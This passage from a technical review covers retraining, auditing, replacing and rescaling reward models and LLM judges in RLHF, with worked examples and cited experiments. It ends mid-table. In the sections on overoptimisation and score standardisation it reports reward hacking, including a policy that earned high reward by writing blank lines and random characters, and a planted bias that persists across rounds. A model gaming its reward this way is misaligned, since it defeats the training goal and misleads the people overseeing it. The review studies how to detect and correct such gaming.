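Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of one, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Waiting for two low readings in a row cuts this to about 2%, but if the grader is failing, the policy trains on it for one more stage.

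*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule for acting under this uncertainty. A team should retrain when

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of carrying on after a shift}}.$$

If a refit costs \$3,000 and training on a failing grader would waste \$20,000, the team should refit once the estimated probability that the grader is failing exceeds 15%, even if the grader is probably still sound. The same source recommends raising the estimated probability of a shift around known changes, which in policy training could include a new set of prompts.

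The rule assumes that retraining prevents most of the loss, which depends on how quickly the new labels arrive. As *When to Retrain* points out, the old model stays in use until the new one is ready. If a refit would come so late that it saved only a quarter of the \$20,000, the threshold would rise to 60%. If the labels would arrive after the run ends, no probability of failure would justify a refit for that run, and the team would have to pause training or accept the risk.

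### Continuous updating at Google DeepMind

The most detailed recent comparison of timings comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts, which they used in batches of 64, with one choice between two answers for each prompt. They compared four methods:

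| Method | Answers to label | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Fit the reward model once, after all the choices are in, then train the policy |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Refit the reward model and retrain the policy from their initial weights every 400 batches |
| Online | Two at random out of 16 from the current policy | Adjust both after every batch |
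| Information-directed | The most informative two out of 16 from the current policy | Adjust both after every batch |

Updating the reward model on new choices after every batch was not enough to keep online training stable. The policy improved at first and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but both gave a worse policy than the team's eventual solution, a small change to the training signal.

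When the policy learns from a pair of answers, the strength of the push on answer $Y$ is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that people would choose $Y$ over the other answer. If $p$ is 0.7, the better answer gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge:

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

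With an illustrative $\epsilon = 0.05$, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15. This helps, plausibly because making an answer less likely does not specify what the policy should write instead. Many such reductions could move the policy towards incoherent text, whereas the constant favours text it already writes.

To choose informative pairs, the information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases the model's size by well under 5%. The networks are trained on the same choices but start from different random weights. Each prompt has 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs, and the method selects for labeling the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble.

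This variance measures how much the networks disagree, not how close the contest is between two answers. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of being chosen, the variance is zero, even though they all predict that people will be evenly split. If half of them give it 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a human choice would help show which half is right. In one of the team's examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

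Information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also beat offline training, but by less, so the tenfold reduction in choices comes from fresh answers and frequent updates as well as careful selection. The reduction is relative to offline training, not periodic relabelling. The periodic method's first update came after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 none of its labelled answers had come from a trained policy. The team notes that shorter periods improve the periodic method but require more training from scratch. A version that refitted every 40 batches would be a stronger baseline.

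A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, rather than people, supplied both the training choices and the final win rates. It sampled each choice from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, which imitates careless labelling but not labellers who are misled or who change their criteria. It also answered immediately. With 20,000 choices in batches of 64, people would hold up training about 313 times. If they took ten minutes per batch, training would wait 52 hours in total, which is bearable only with labellers on call.

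Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million choices would achieve the same win rate as a billion offline ones. They extrapolated from curves of the form $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the win rate, $n$ the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends to 5 times that number for their method and 5,000 times for the offline one. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a 100% win rate.

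### Making each label go further

Asghari and colleagues' online methods also get more than one training pair out of each choice. After every 64 choices, the updated reward model provides the training signal for up to 256 pairs of answers, half of them for unlabelled prompts.

Singhal and colleagues had tested this idea two years earlier. In D2PO, the policy writes pairs of answers and a reward model picks the better answer in each pair. The policy learns from these picks through direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method. At intervals, a more reliable labeller judges a few of the pairs, and the reward model learns only from those judgements. In the word-list task, this labeller judged 2 of every 32 pairs, so 4,000 of its labels supported training on 64,000 pairs.

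The updated reward models stayed above chance, and some became more accurate as the policy changed. On three of the four simple tasks, D2PO used the labels it collected more efficiently than training the policy on those labels alone, though its advantage on arithmetic was unclear. The researchers report that D2PO needed 100 labels on the word-list task to reach a reward that otherwise took 300. But the reward they give is about 35, above the task's maximum of 30, so the figures may belong to a different task. D2PO is best seen as an early demonstration, because programs and models supplied all the labels and some of the policies had only 125 million parameters.

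Cheap labels from the reward model also repeat its mistakes, such as a preference for length, until the bought labels correct them.

Lail addresses the related problem of choosing which outputs experts should label when an LLM is the judge. A judge's prediction can be uncertain because experts disagree with each other or because the judge has too little information about what experts think. More labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Lail separates the two by treating each prediction as equivalent to a few expert labels, and it estimates how many with a regression on the labels already collected.

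Suppose a judge predicts that 60% of experts would approve an output, and this prediction is given the weight of 5 labels. It then counts as 3 approvals and 2 rejections. A second output has the same prediction plus 10 real labels, 6 approvals and 4 rejections, which brings its total to 9 approvals and 6 rejections. Both estimates are 60%, so a rule based only on how divided the experts seem would give the outputs equal priority. But one more approval would raise the first estimate to 67% and the second to only 62.5%, so the first output should get the next label.

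Lail compared several rules for choosing a tenth of the 3,113 sentence pairs for expert labelling. Error was measured as the gap between the estimated and actual shares of annotators giving each label, summed over the chosen items. Choosing by the judge's epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, and the difference from 15.0 is too small to matter. However, the fewest-labels rule would not help with a policy's new outputs, because none of them has any labels yet. For those, the method would have to identify which outputs are unfamiliar to the judge. The sentence pairs barely tested this, because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all of them.

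### Does targeting beat random selection?

In the Google DeepMind experiment, choosing the most informative pairs clearly beat choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found no consistent gain in win rate over random selection from a rule that picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with the rule. The experiments used online direct preference optimisation, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and automated labellers.

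The one exception was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on a weak judge's labels. Its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12 points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, and by 0.4 with the selection rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection usually does well because answers from the current policy are already relevant. They used the labels to train the policy directly, so their experiment does not show how selection affects a separate reward model. Ye and Benton also found no benefit from selecting samples when they updated an LLM judge.

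The choice of rule matters as well. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers from 30 language models, used different rules to pick one pair per prompt, and had an LLM judge label it. They then trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels. The table gives the gains over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair to label | Reward model's gain | Policy's average gain |
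|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |

The researchers count differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as significant. By that standard, compared with random selection, choosing the most uncertain pairs did not improve the reward model and made the policy worse. Choosing pairs with large gaps improved both. Melikidze and colleagues think that comparisons between two strong answers give a noisier signal. But answers from 30 models differ far more than answers from one trained policy, so one policy may offer few large gaps to choose from.

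Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite, which is to label pairs where it is still unclear which answer is preferred. For example, a pair whose score difference probably lies between −0.5 and 0.7 deserves a label more than one whose difference probably lies between 1 and 5, because either answer in the first pair could be better. The estimate for the second pair is less precise, but the winner is already clear. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

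The two recommendations serve different goals. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, including near-ties, and assume that a simple formula can describe people's preferences exactly. Near-ties matter less for policy training, and human labels are least reliable on them.

Which policies the answers come from also matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse a case with one good answer and two equally bad ones. They prove that an existing method, which compares two answers from the current policy, has at least a 16% chance of comparing only the bad answers with each other for a very long time, without learning that the third is better. Comparing the current policy with a fixed starting policy can also fail, because a much-improved policy wins almost every time and the choices reveal little. Li and Yan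 therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. Their proof covers a simplified setting with no prompts, but the advice fits the practice of showing labellers answers from several versions of the policy.

An uncertain output can also be irrelevant. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a navigation task, where the location with the most uncertain predicted reward may be far from any good route. Its method selects uncertain locations that also lie on the way to promising ones. With a language model, sampling from the current policy already excludes many irrelevant outputs.

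None of the uncertainty rules reliably finds errors that the grader makes confidently. In the length example, the members of an ensemble would all overrate the 600-word answer equally, so Asghari and colleagues' rule would skip the pairs that could reveal the error. Random selection would sometimes select some of them. A sensible default is therefore to label random outputs from the current policy, pair some of them with answers from earlier versions, and spend only part of the budget on targeted pairs.

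### Why the audit sample must stay random

A team that targets which pairs to label for training still needs a random sample to audit the grader. Suppose a grader is 80% accurate on nine-tenths of the policy's pairs and 40% accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 76%. If a selection rule takes half its pairs from that last tenth, the grader will look only 60% accurate, and a trigger set at 70% will fire even though overall accuracy is above that threshold. After a refit, the rule will pick different pairs, so the team cannot compare the new figure with the old one.

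Weighting can sometimes correct this. The difficult pairs are five times as common in the labelled sample as in the policy's output, so each would get a weight of one-fifth. Each of the other pairs would get a weight of 1.8, and the estimate would return to 76%. But this works only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain pair gives the others no chance, and weighting can't recover how people would have labelled them.

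A random audit also catches faults that nobody thought to look for. If 2% of a policy's answers have a new fault, about 50 of 1,250 random pairs will include at least one such answer. Fifty pairs are enough to notice the fault, but too few to measure the grader's accuracy on it precisely.

### A label budget for one run

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has \$15,000 for a training run and pays \$1 per label. It plans to audit the reward model before training and again when the policy reaches 5, 10 and 15 nats from the starting model.

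| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Fitting the first reward model | 6,000 |
| Four random audits of 1,250 pairs each | 5,000 |
| Second opinions on 250 pairs from each audit | 1,000 |
| Reserve for retraining and final checks | 3,000 |
| **Total** | **15,000** |

In the first audit, the reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs. The team keeps 500 of the audited pairs as a permanent test set and frees the other 750 for later training. At 5 nats, agreement is 74%. The drop is well within the margin of error, so the team continues training and leaves the reserve untouched.

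At 10 nats, agreement has fallen to 68%. The second opinions show that labellers agree with one another about as often as before, so harder comparisons probably don't explain the fall. The team pauses training and uses 2,000 labels from the reserve. Half go to random pairs from the current policy, and half go to pairs with one answer from the current policy and one from the 5-nat checkpoint.

The team first refits the reward model on 10,000 labels, leaving out the 1,250 pairs from the latest audit. It then uses those audit pairs to compare the old and new reward models, and checks the new one on the 500 fixed pairs to make sure it hasn't got worse on older outputs. If the new reward model is better, the team adds the audit pairs, refits again on all 11,250 labels and resumes training.

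The audit at 15 nats shows whether the refitted reward model is still accurate on the policy's current outputs. The team uses the last 1,000 labels to compare the final policy's answers directly with those from the 10-nat checkpoint. This gives a win rate that does not depend on the reward model and has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

A smaller budget would need a different split, because an audit that can detect a 5-point fall takes 1,250 pairs whatever the budget. Four such audits would take 5,000 labels. A team with only 3,000 could instead run two audits of 330 pairs each, which would detect a 10-point fall, and keep 2,340 labels for training.

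## Retraining or replacing a reward model

Once a team has new labels, it can refit the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. Supporters of iterated RLHF expect each round to bring the reward model closer to people's judgments. A sceptic could reply that every new reward model has its own errors, so the next policy will exploit those instead.

Either could happen in the length example. If the grader can only fit a straight line, the first labels give it an upward slope, so the policy moves to 600 words. Refitting on the new answers alone gives a downward slope, so the next policy writes the shortest answers it can. Labels on those answers tilt the line up again, and the policy never settles on 300 words, the length people like best. A grader that can fit a curve and is trained on both batches of labels would get the length right after one refit.

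### Four rounds against a gold grader

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold grader with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers fitted a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every method.

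The most reliable method kept all the labels and restarted the policy from the original model each time. It narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

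In this simulation, retraining did more than postpone the problem, but further rounds are not guaranteed to remove it. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if refitting it on the outputs of a policy trained against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated refitting has been proved to reach such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Policy training generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in two scores can change which output scores highest.

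The researchers also compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with the distribution of gold scores. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, even where the averages looked similar. This comparison can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because two graders can produce identical distributions while disagreeing about every pair of answers. For example, one grader might score three answers 1, 2 and 3 while the other scores them 3, 2 and 1.

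### Which labels to keep

Wolf and colleagues fitted each reward model to all the labels collected so far, to the newest 1,000, or to 1,000 drawn equally from every round. All three did much better than a single round. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the mixed sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone.

By the fourth round, the reward model that used everything had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000, so part of its lead came from having more labels. The newest-only method gives cleaner evidence about the effect of fresh labels, because it held up much better even though it used no more labels than the first round had and its policy also restarted from the original model. The experiment didn't compare 4,000 labels gathered over four rounds with 4,000 labels on the starting policy's outputs, which is the comparison a team with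 a fixed budget would most like to see.

Results from a much larger set of human labels also support keeping old data. Nie and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter reward models on the September 2024 batch of labels for existing conversations. The September model scored 72.5%, and the December model, which was also trained on three later batches, scored 74.2%. The researchers attribute this result to keeping the annotators' instructions almost constant. If the instructions change substantially, old and new labels may contradict each other, and a team should relabel some old pairs before combining the two sets.

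Refitting on everything takes longer each time. A team that did so weekly for a year would process 1,378 batches in total, compared with 52 if it used each batch once. Updating the existing reward model on the new labels alone is cheaper but can erase what it learned earlier. *HPSv3++* (2026), which concerns reward models for image generators, describes a way to reduce this forgetting. At each step, the method computes one gradient on new comparisons, $g_{\text{new}}$, and another on old ones, $g_{\text{ref}}$. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

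$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

With $g_{\text{new}} = (3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0,1)$, the result is $(3,0)$. The update keeps its movement in the first direction and no longer undoes earlier learning in the second. The method saves computing time, but it still needs old comparisons, so a team can't discard its labels.

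### Combining successive reward models

After four rounds, a team has four reward models and could use them all. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights to make a single model. With 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging clearly improved on the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better than the newest model alone, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

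The members of such an ensemble are trained on outputs from different policies, unlike those of the single-round ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested. This adds variety but also brings back the older models' mistakes. In the length example, the first reward model scores the long answer 8 and the short one 6. If the refitted model correctly scores them 2 and 6, the averages are 5 and 6, and the short answer's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1. Taking the lowest score restores the full lead here, but it would also preserve any score that an old model had set too low.

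Running several reward models also takes more memory and computing time at every step of policy training. If a team still has its old labels, fitting one new reward model to all its labels is simpler and did at least as well in these tests.

### Where to restart the policy

The policy can restart from the original model in every round, as Anthropic did in its weekly cycles, according to Wolf and colleagues. It can also continue from the latest policy, or start from a point between the two, which the researchers obtained by averaging the weights from the beginning and end of the previous round.

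Restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging the weights gave steady improvement, but it couldn't fix the worst runs and didn't fully match restarting.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why restarting is safe. Suppose the first round, with reward model $r_1$, reaches its optimum, $\pi_1 \propto \rho\,e^{r_1/\beta}$. If the second round starts from $\pi_1$ and measures the penalty from there, its optimum is

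$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta} = \rho\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}.$$

The continued policy behaves as if the team had trained it on the sum of both reward models. In the length example with $\beta = 1$, restarting the policy with a corrected reward model divides the long answer's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. If the policy continues instead, the first model's 2-point mistake still counts, and the odds fall only by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

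By the same sum, restarting discards the progress from earlier rounds, so the policy has to make all its progress in one round. If both reward models correctly score one answer 1 point higher than another, a continued policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^2$, while a restarted one multiplies them only by $e$. Real runs don't reach these optima, but the trade-off is similar.

Recovery is even harder when a policy's answers have become less varied, and Wolf and colleagues say this is why the continued policies failed. Suppose a policy writes a short answer only once in a thousand samples. If training draws eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts will produce a short one, so even a perfect grader will rarely have one to reward.

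Continuing to train the same policy after refitting the reward model can work. Ackermann and colleagues did this after each refit, and their policy still beat ordinary training. A reasonable but untested rule is to continue only from a checkpoint that people still prefer to the one before it.

Nie and colleagues report that Meta's chat team starts each new policy from the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint and first fine-tunes it on selected answers to recent prompts. For each prompt, the team picks the most suitable model from a pool of candidates, has it write several answers, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest if that score passes a threshold. The new policy can learn from its predecessors' best answers without inheriting their weights, but it can also inherit the reward model's mistakes, because the reward model picks the answers.

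### Can the reward model train a new policy?

Restarting policy training is demanding for a reward model because it has to guide the policy from its first outputs to its best ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can work well for the policy it was trained alongside but fail to train another policy.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated running robot while a reward model learned from a program's comparisons of the robot's movements. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots from random starting weights. Training the original robot for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons, made it run better but made the new robots run worse. In the longer runs, most of the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model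 had too few examples of the stages between bad and good running to guide a new robot.

In a second task, agents earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores to unlabelled places there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. However, training the original agent for longer did not clearly worsen the problem in these simpler tasks, so the explanation for the running robot may not apply generally.

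Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used corrected reward functions to train new policies for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, and all three performed almost optimally. The glucose policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

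A language model already writes coherent text at the start, so it doesn't need a reward model that can train a policy from scratch. Wolf and colleagues also trained fairly good policies from the original model with only the newest labels. Still, a team that restarts its policy has a good reason to keep some labels on early outputs. The team can test the reward model by freezing it, training a second policy with a different random seed, and asking people to compare the two policies.

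### When retraining reinforces a mistake

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make errors worse because the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. Standard training considers only an output's current score, $r(x,y)$. They derive a fuller reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle,$$

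where $I(x,y)$ estimates how adding that output to the training data would change the reward model's weights, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which such a change raises the policy's average score. If labels on an output would lead to lower scores in future, the second term is negative and the output becomes less attractive now.

Computing this term exactly is impractical for a large model. The simplest form of the approximation uses the difference between an output's scores under the last two reward models. If a refit has just lowered the score from 5 to 4, the method deducts a further amount proportional to that 1-point drop.

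The researchers tested a version for pairs with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a language model in place of human labellers. Another model judged answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false answers. It preferred the corrected method 242 times and ordinary retraining 201 times, with 374 ties. This advantage is small, and because the experiment didn't include a policy trained against a fixed reward model, it doesn't show that ordinary retraining did any harm. The researchers retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limited what it could learn from new labels.

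Their simulations are more informative about the cause. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and ordinary retraining worked much better with a larger one. The straight-line grader fails for the same reason. Retraining can also be slow to remove a fault that tends to occur in good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, a planted bias grew about as much in the second and third rounds as in the first, and was largely suppressed only in the fifth.

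### How far the simulations carry over

A gold grader applies the same standard in every round, whereas human labelers can tire or change their criteria after reading new outputs. The policy can become better at misleading a gold grader only by exploiting weaknesses the grader already has. Wolf and colleagues' results therefore show what retraining can do with consistent labels. With human labels, later rounds could help less if the policy's mistakes become harder to spot.

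Their reward models were also small and trained on little data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the first round here used 1,000, which left unusual room for improvement. The collapse also occurred at 200 nats, far beyond the 6 to 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held their style policies.

The levelling off after three rounds may not carry over either. At Meta, version 14 of the chat model raised one measure of engagement by 8.8% and another by 11.2%, although version 12 had overoptimised. Nie and colleagues had new prompts, new features and changing users, so their later rounds provided more new information than repeated sets of instructions from one benchmark. Both settings support keeping old labels, but the evidence for restarting the policy comes mainly from the small simulation.

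A study with human labellers could give three branches of a larger policy 20,000 labels each. One branch would use them all on the starting policy's outputs. The other two would collect 5,000 in each of four rounds and keep them all, but one would restart its policy each round while the other continued training its current policy. The branches could share their early labels, so the study would need about 45,000 for training, plus 1,000 comparisons between each pair of final policies. At a dollar each, that comes to \$48,000, or \$144,000 with three random seeds. The study would show whether fresh outputs help when the number of labels is fixed, and whether a capable policy loses much progress when it is restarted.

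### When to replace the reward model

Sometimes new labels can't repair a reward model because it is too small or started from an unsuitable language model. The experiments on capacity support this general point. The following signs that a model needs replacing are practical advice, and no experiment described here tested them as a way to decide.

Two results after refitting suggest that a reward model may need to be replaced. If labellers agree with one another about the new pairs but the refitted model still does badly on held-out pairs from the same batch, it may be unable to represent what they care about. If refitting improves accuracy on new outputs but lowers it on the permanent test set, round after round, the model may be unable to fit both at once.

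To decide whether to retrain or replace a reward model, a team can fit the current model and a larger one to half the labels and then to all of them. If the current model's accuracy rises from 66% to 67% and the larger one's from 69% to 73%, more labels would probably do little for the current model, and the team should consider replacing it. If both stay at 67%, the labels or the instructions are more likely to be the problem, and a new reward model would learn the same contradictions.

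### Comparing the old and new graders

The old and new graders should both score the same audit pairs, which neither has trained on. Even then, the comparison favours the new grader, because training has made the policy produce many outputs that the old grader overrates and has not yet optimised the policy against the new grader's errors.

This advantage can be large. In the earlier example, a grader whose errors varied as much as true quality ranked only about 59% of pairs correctly among the 1% of outputs it scored highest. A new grader with independent errors of the same size would rank about 70% of those pairs correctly. The new grader looks 11 points better although it is no more accurate overall, and its accuracy will also fall once a policy trains against it. The team should therefore train briefly against the new grader and audit it again on the resulting outputs.

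Unreliable labels can hide a real difference between graders. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then tested a reward model before and after training it on pairs with unanimous labels. Its accuracy stayed at 59.0% when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. Collecting several labels per audit pair can therefore be worthwhile when two graders are close in accuracy. But unanimous pairs tend to be the easy ones, so the team should also report results for the full set.

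The more accurate of two graders may still be the worse choice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better policies, and that results also depended on how widely the scores varied. A grader that gives nearly the same score to every answer provides little guidance, even if it ranks them correctly. The safest test is to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one against each grader, and have people compare their answers.

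### Matching the scores

A new reward model may use a different scale. Suppose the old one gives the current policy's outputs an average of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 among answers to the same prompt, and the new one gives the same outputs an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. Without rescaling, a typical difference between answers would be 6.25 times as large, which would weaken the KL penalty as much as cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.016.

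The team can prevent this with

$$r' = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(r_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is an average and each $\sigma$ a standard deviation on that shared set of outputs. A new score of 45 becomes 2.8. Rescaling doesn't change the order of any outputs. Matching the averages matters for algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which learn to predict the expected score and would otherwise be badly wrong just after the switch.

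Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) subtract each batch's average score and divide by its standard deviation, so a change in the reward model's scale or offset has no effect. But dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Dividing by a running standard deviation can also slow learning, as in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), where it kept rising during training and shrank the rewards. Measuring the mean and standard deviation once, when the reward model is switched, avoids this drift.

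Rescaling a reward model's scores can't fix its ranking errors. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a policy that earned high rewards by writing empty lines and random characters. The team then standardised the scores at the start of training to make it more stable. But standardising keeps scores in the same order, so if a blank page outscores a good summary beforehand, it still will afterwards.

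### Keeping results comparable

Matching the scales at the switch doesn't make later scores comparable with earlier ones, because the two graders value different things. A team should keep a frozen copy of the old grader and score saved outputs from several checkpoints with both. Here are invented results:

| Checkpoint | Gain over starting policy, old grader | Gain over starting policy, new grader |
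|---|---|---|
| At the switch | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| End of the run | 1.8 | 1.6 |

By the new grader's scores, the policy gained 1.1 points before the switch and 0.5 after it. The later gain is less trustworthy because the policy was then training on the new grader's scores and may have exploited that grader's mistakes. Comparing the old grader's first score with the new grader's last would make the policy appear to have gotten worse, from 2.0 to 1.6.

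To measure whether the policy has improved, the team can ask the same group of labellers, under the same instructions, to compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's. The resulting win rates don't use the reward model's scores, so they stay comparable however many times the team replaces the reward model.

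## Updating an LLM judge: prompts, score corrections and fine-tuning

A team can update an LLM judge in three ways. It can rewrite the judge's prompt, for example by adding a criterion or some graded examples. It can leave the judge unchanged and adjust its scores to match people's more closely. Or it can fine-tune the judge's weights on new labels.

Suppose the grader in the length example is an LLM judge that overrates the 600-word answer. A new rubric line that deducts points beyond 300 words might fix this in minutes, if the team knows what is wrong and the judge applies the line correctly. Fine-tuning takes many more labels, but the team doesn't have to describe the problem. Converting the scores wouldn't help, because the long answer would still score at least as high as the short one.

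### Converting the judge's scores

A judge can rank answers well and still use a different scale from people, for instance by rarely giving less than 3 out of 5. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, correct this with quantile matching, a classical method for making scores from different tests comparable. It replaces each judge score with the human score that has the same position in the ranking. If $F_J(j)$ is the fraction of labelled outputs that the judge scores at $j$ or lower, and $F_H$ is the same function for human scores, the converted score is

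$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big).$$

Here is an invented example in which people give 20% of the outputs a 1, 50% a 3 and 30% a 4:

| Judge's score | Outputs with this score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest 20% | 1 |
| 4 | Next 50% | 3 |
| 5 | Top 30% | 4 |

The streaming version updates both functions after every new label, so the conversion improves as labels arrive. Subasic and colleagues tested it with four judges on five sets of human ratings. It reduced the median error on held-out outputs by 31%, to 0.53 on a five-point scale, and ranked first overall among 17 conversion methods.

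Conversion also needs few labels. For the methods that learn as labels arrive, the error after 200 labels was typically only 5–6% above the lowest error the same run reached. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset whose rubric changes from item to item, probably because a single conversion can't fit many different standards.

The rank correlation between the judges' scores and people's was 0.494 both before and after conversion. Quantile matching can't improve a ranking because it never reverses the order of two scores. If $j_1 > j_2$, then $F_J(j_1) \ge F_J(j_2)$, so $g(j_1) \ge g(j_2)$. In the length example, scores of 8 and 6 could become 5 and 2, or both could become 4, but the short answer could never get the higher score.

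Quantile matching also ignores which human score belongs to which output. After matching, even a judge that scored outputs at random would have scores distributed much like people's, so a team still has to compare the judge and human scores for each output.

A conversion can still affect policy training by changing the gaps between scores. If three answers score 3, 4 and 5, the average is 4 and the middle answer has an advantage of zero. The conversion in the table changes the scores to 1, 3 and 4. The average is then about 2.7 and the middle answer's advantage is about +0.3, so training would make that answer slightly more likely. Subasic and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether such changes help.

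Correcting a judge's scores can change how answers rank when the judge scores several criteria separately and the team adds up the results. Suppose one answer gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for style, and another gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for style. The first leads by 7 points to 6. If people's style scores vary less than the judge's, the correction might lower a 5 for style to a 3 and leave a 2 unchanged. If the accuracy scores stay the same, the second answer now leads by 6 to 5. This is one reason to fit a separate conversion for each criterion, as Subasic and colleagues recommend.

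### Rewriting the rubric

Unclear instructions can make a judge rank outputs wrongly, and a better prompt can fix this. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the toxicity of a shopping chatbot's replies from 1 (very toxic) to 5 (harmless). With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B partly used the scale backwards, and its agreement with human annotators was −0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With the longer guideline that the annotators had used, agreement rose to 0.64.

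Further rewriting of the prompt may achieve much less. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with reference scores, looked for a pattern in the mistakes and changed the prompt. The exact matches below are numbers of repositories, calculated from his percentages.

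| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
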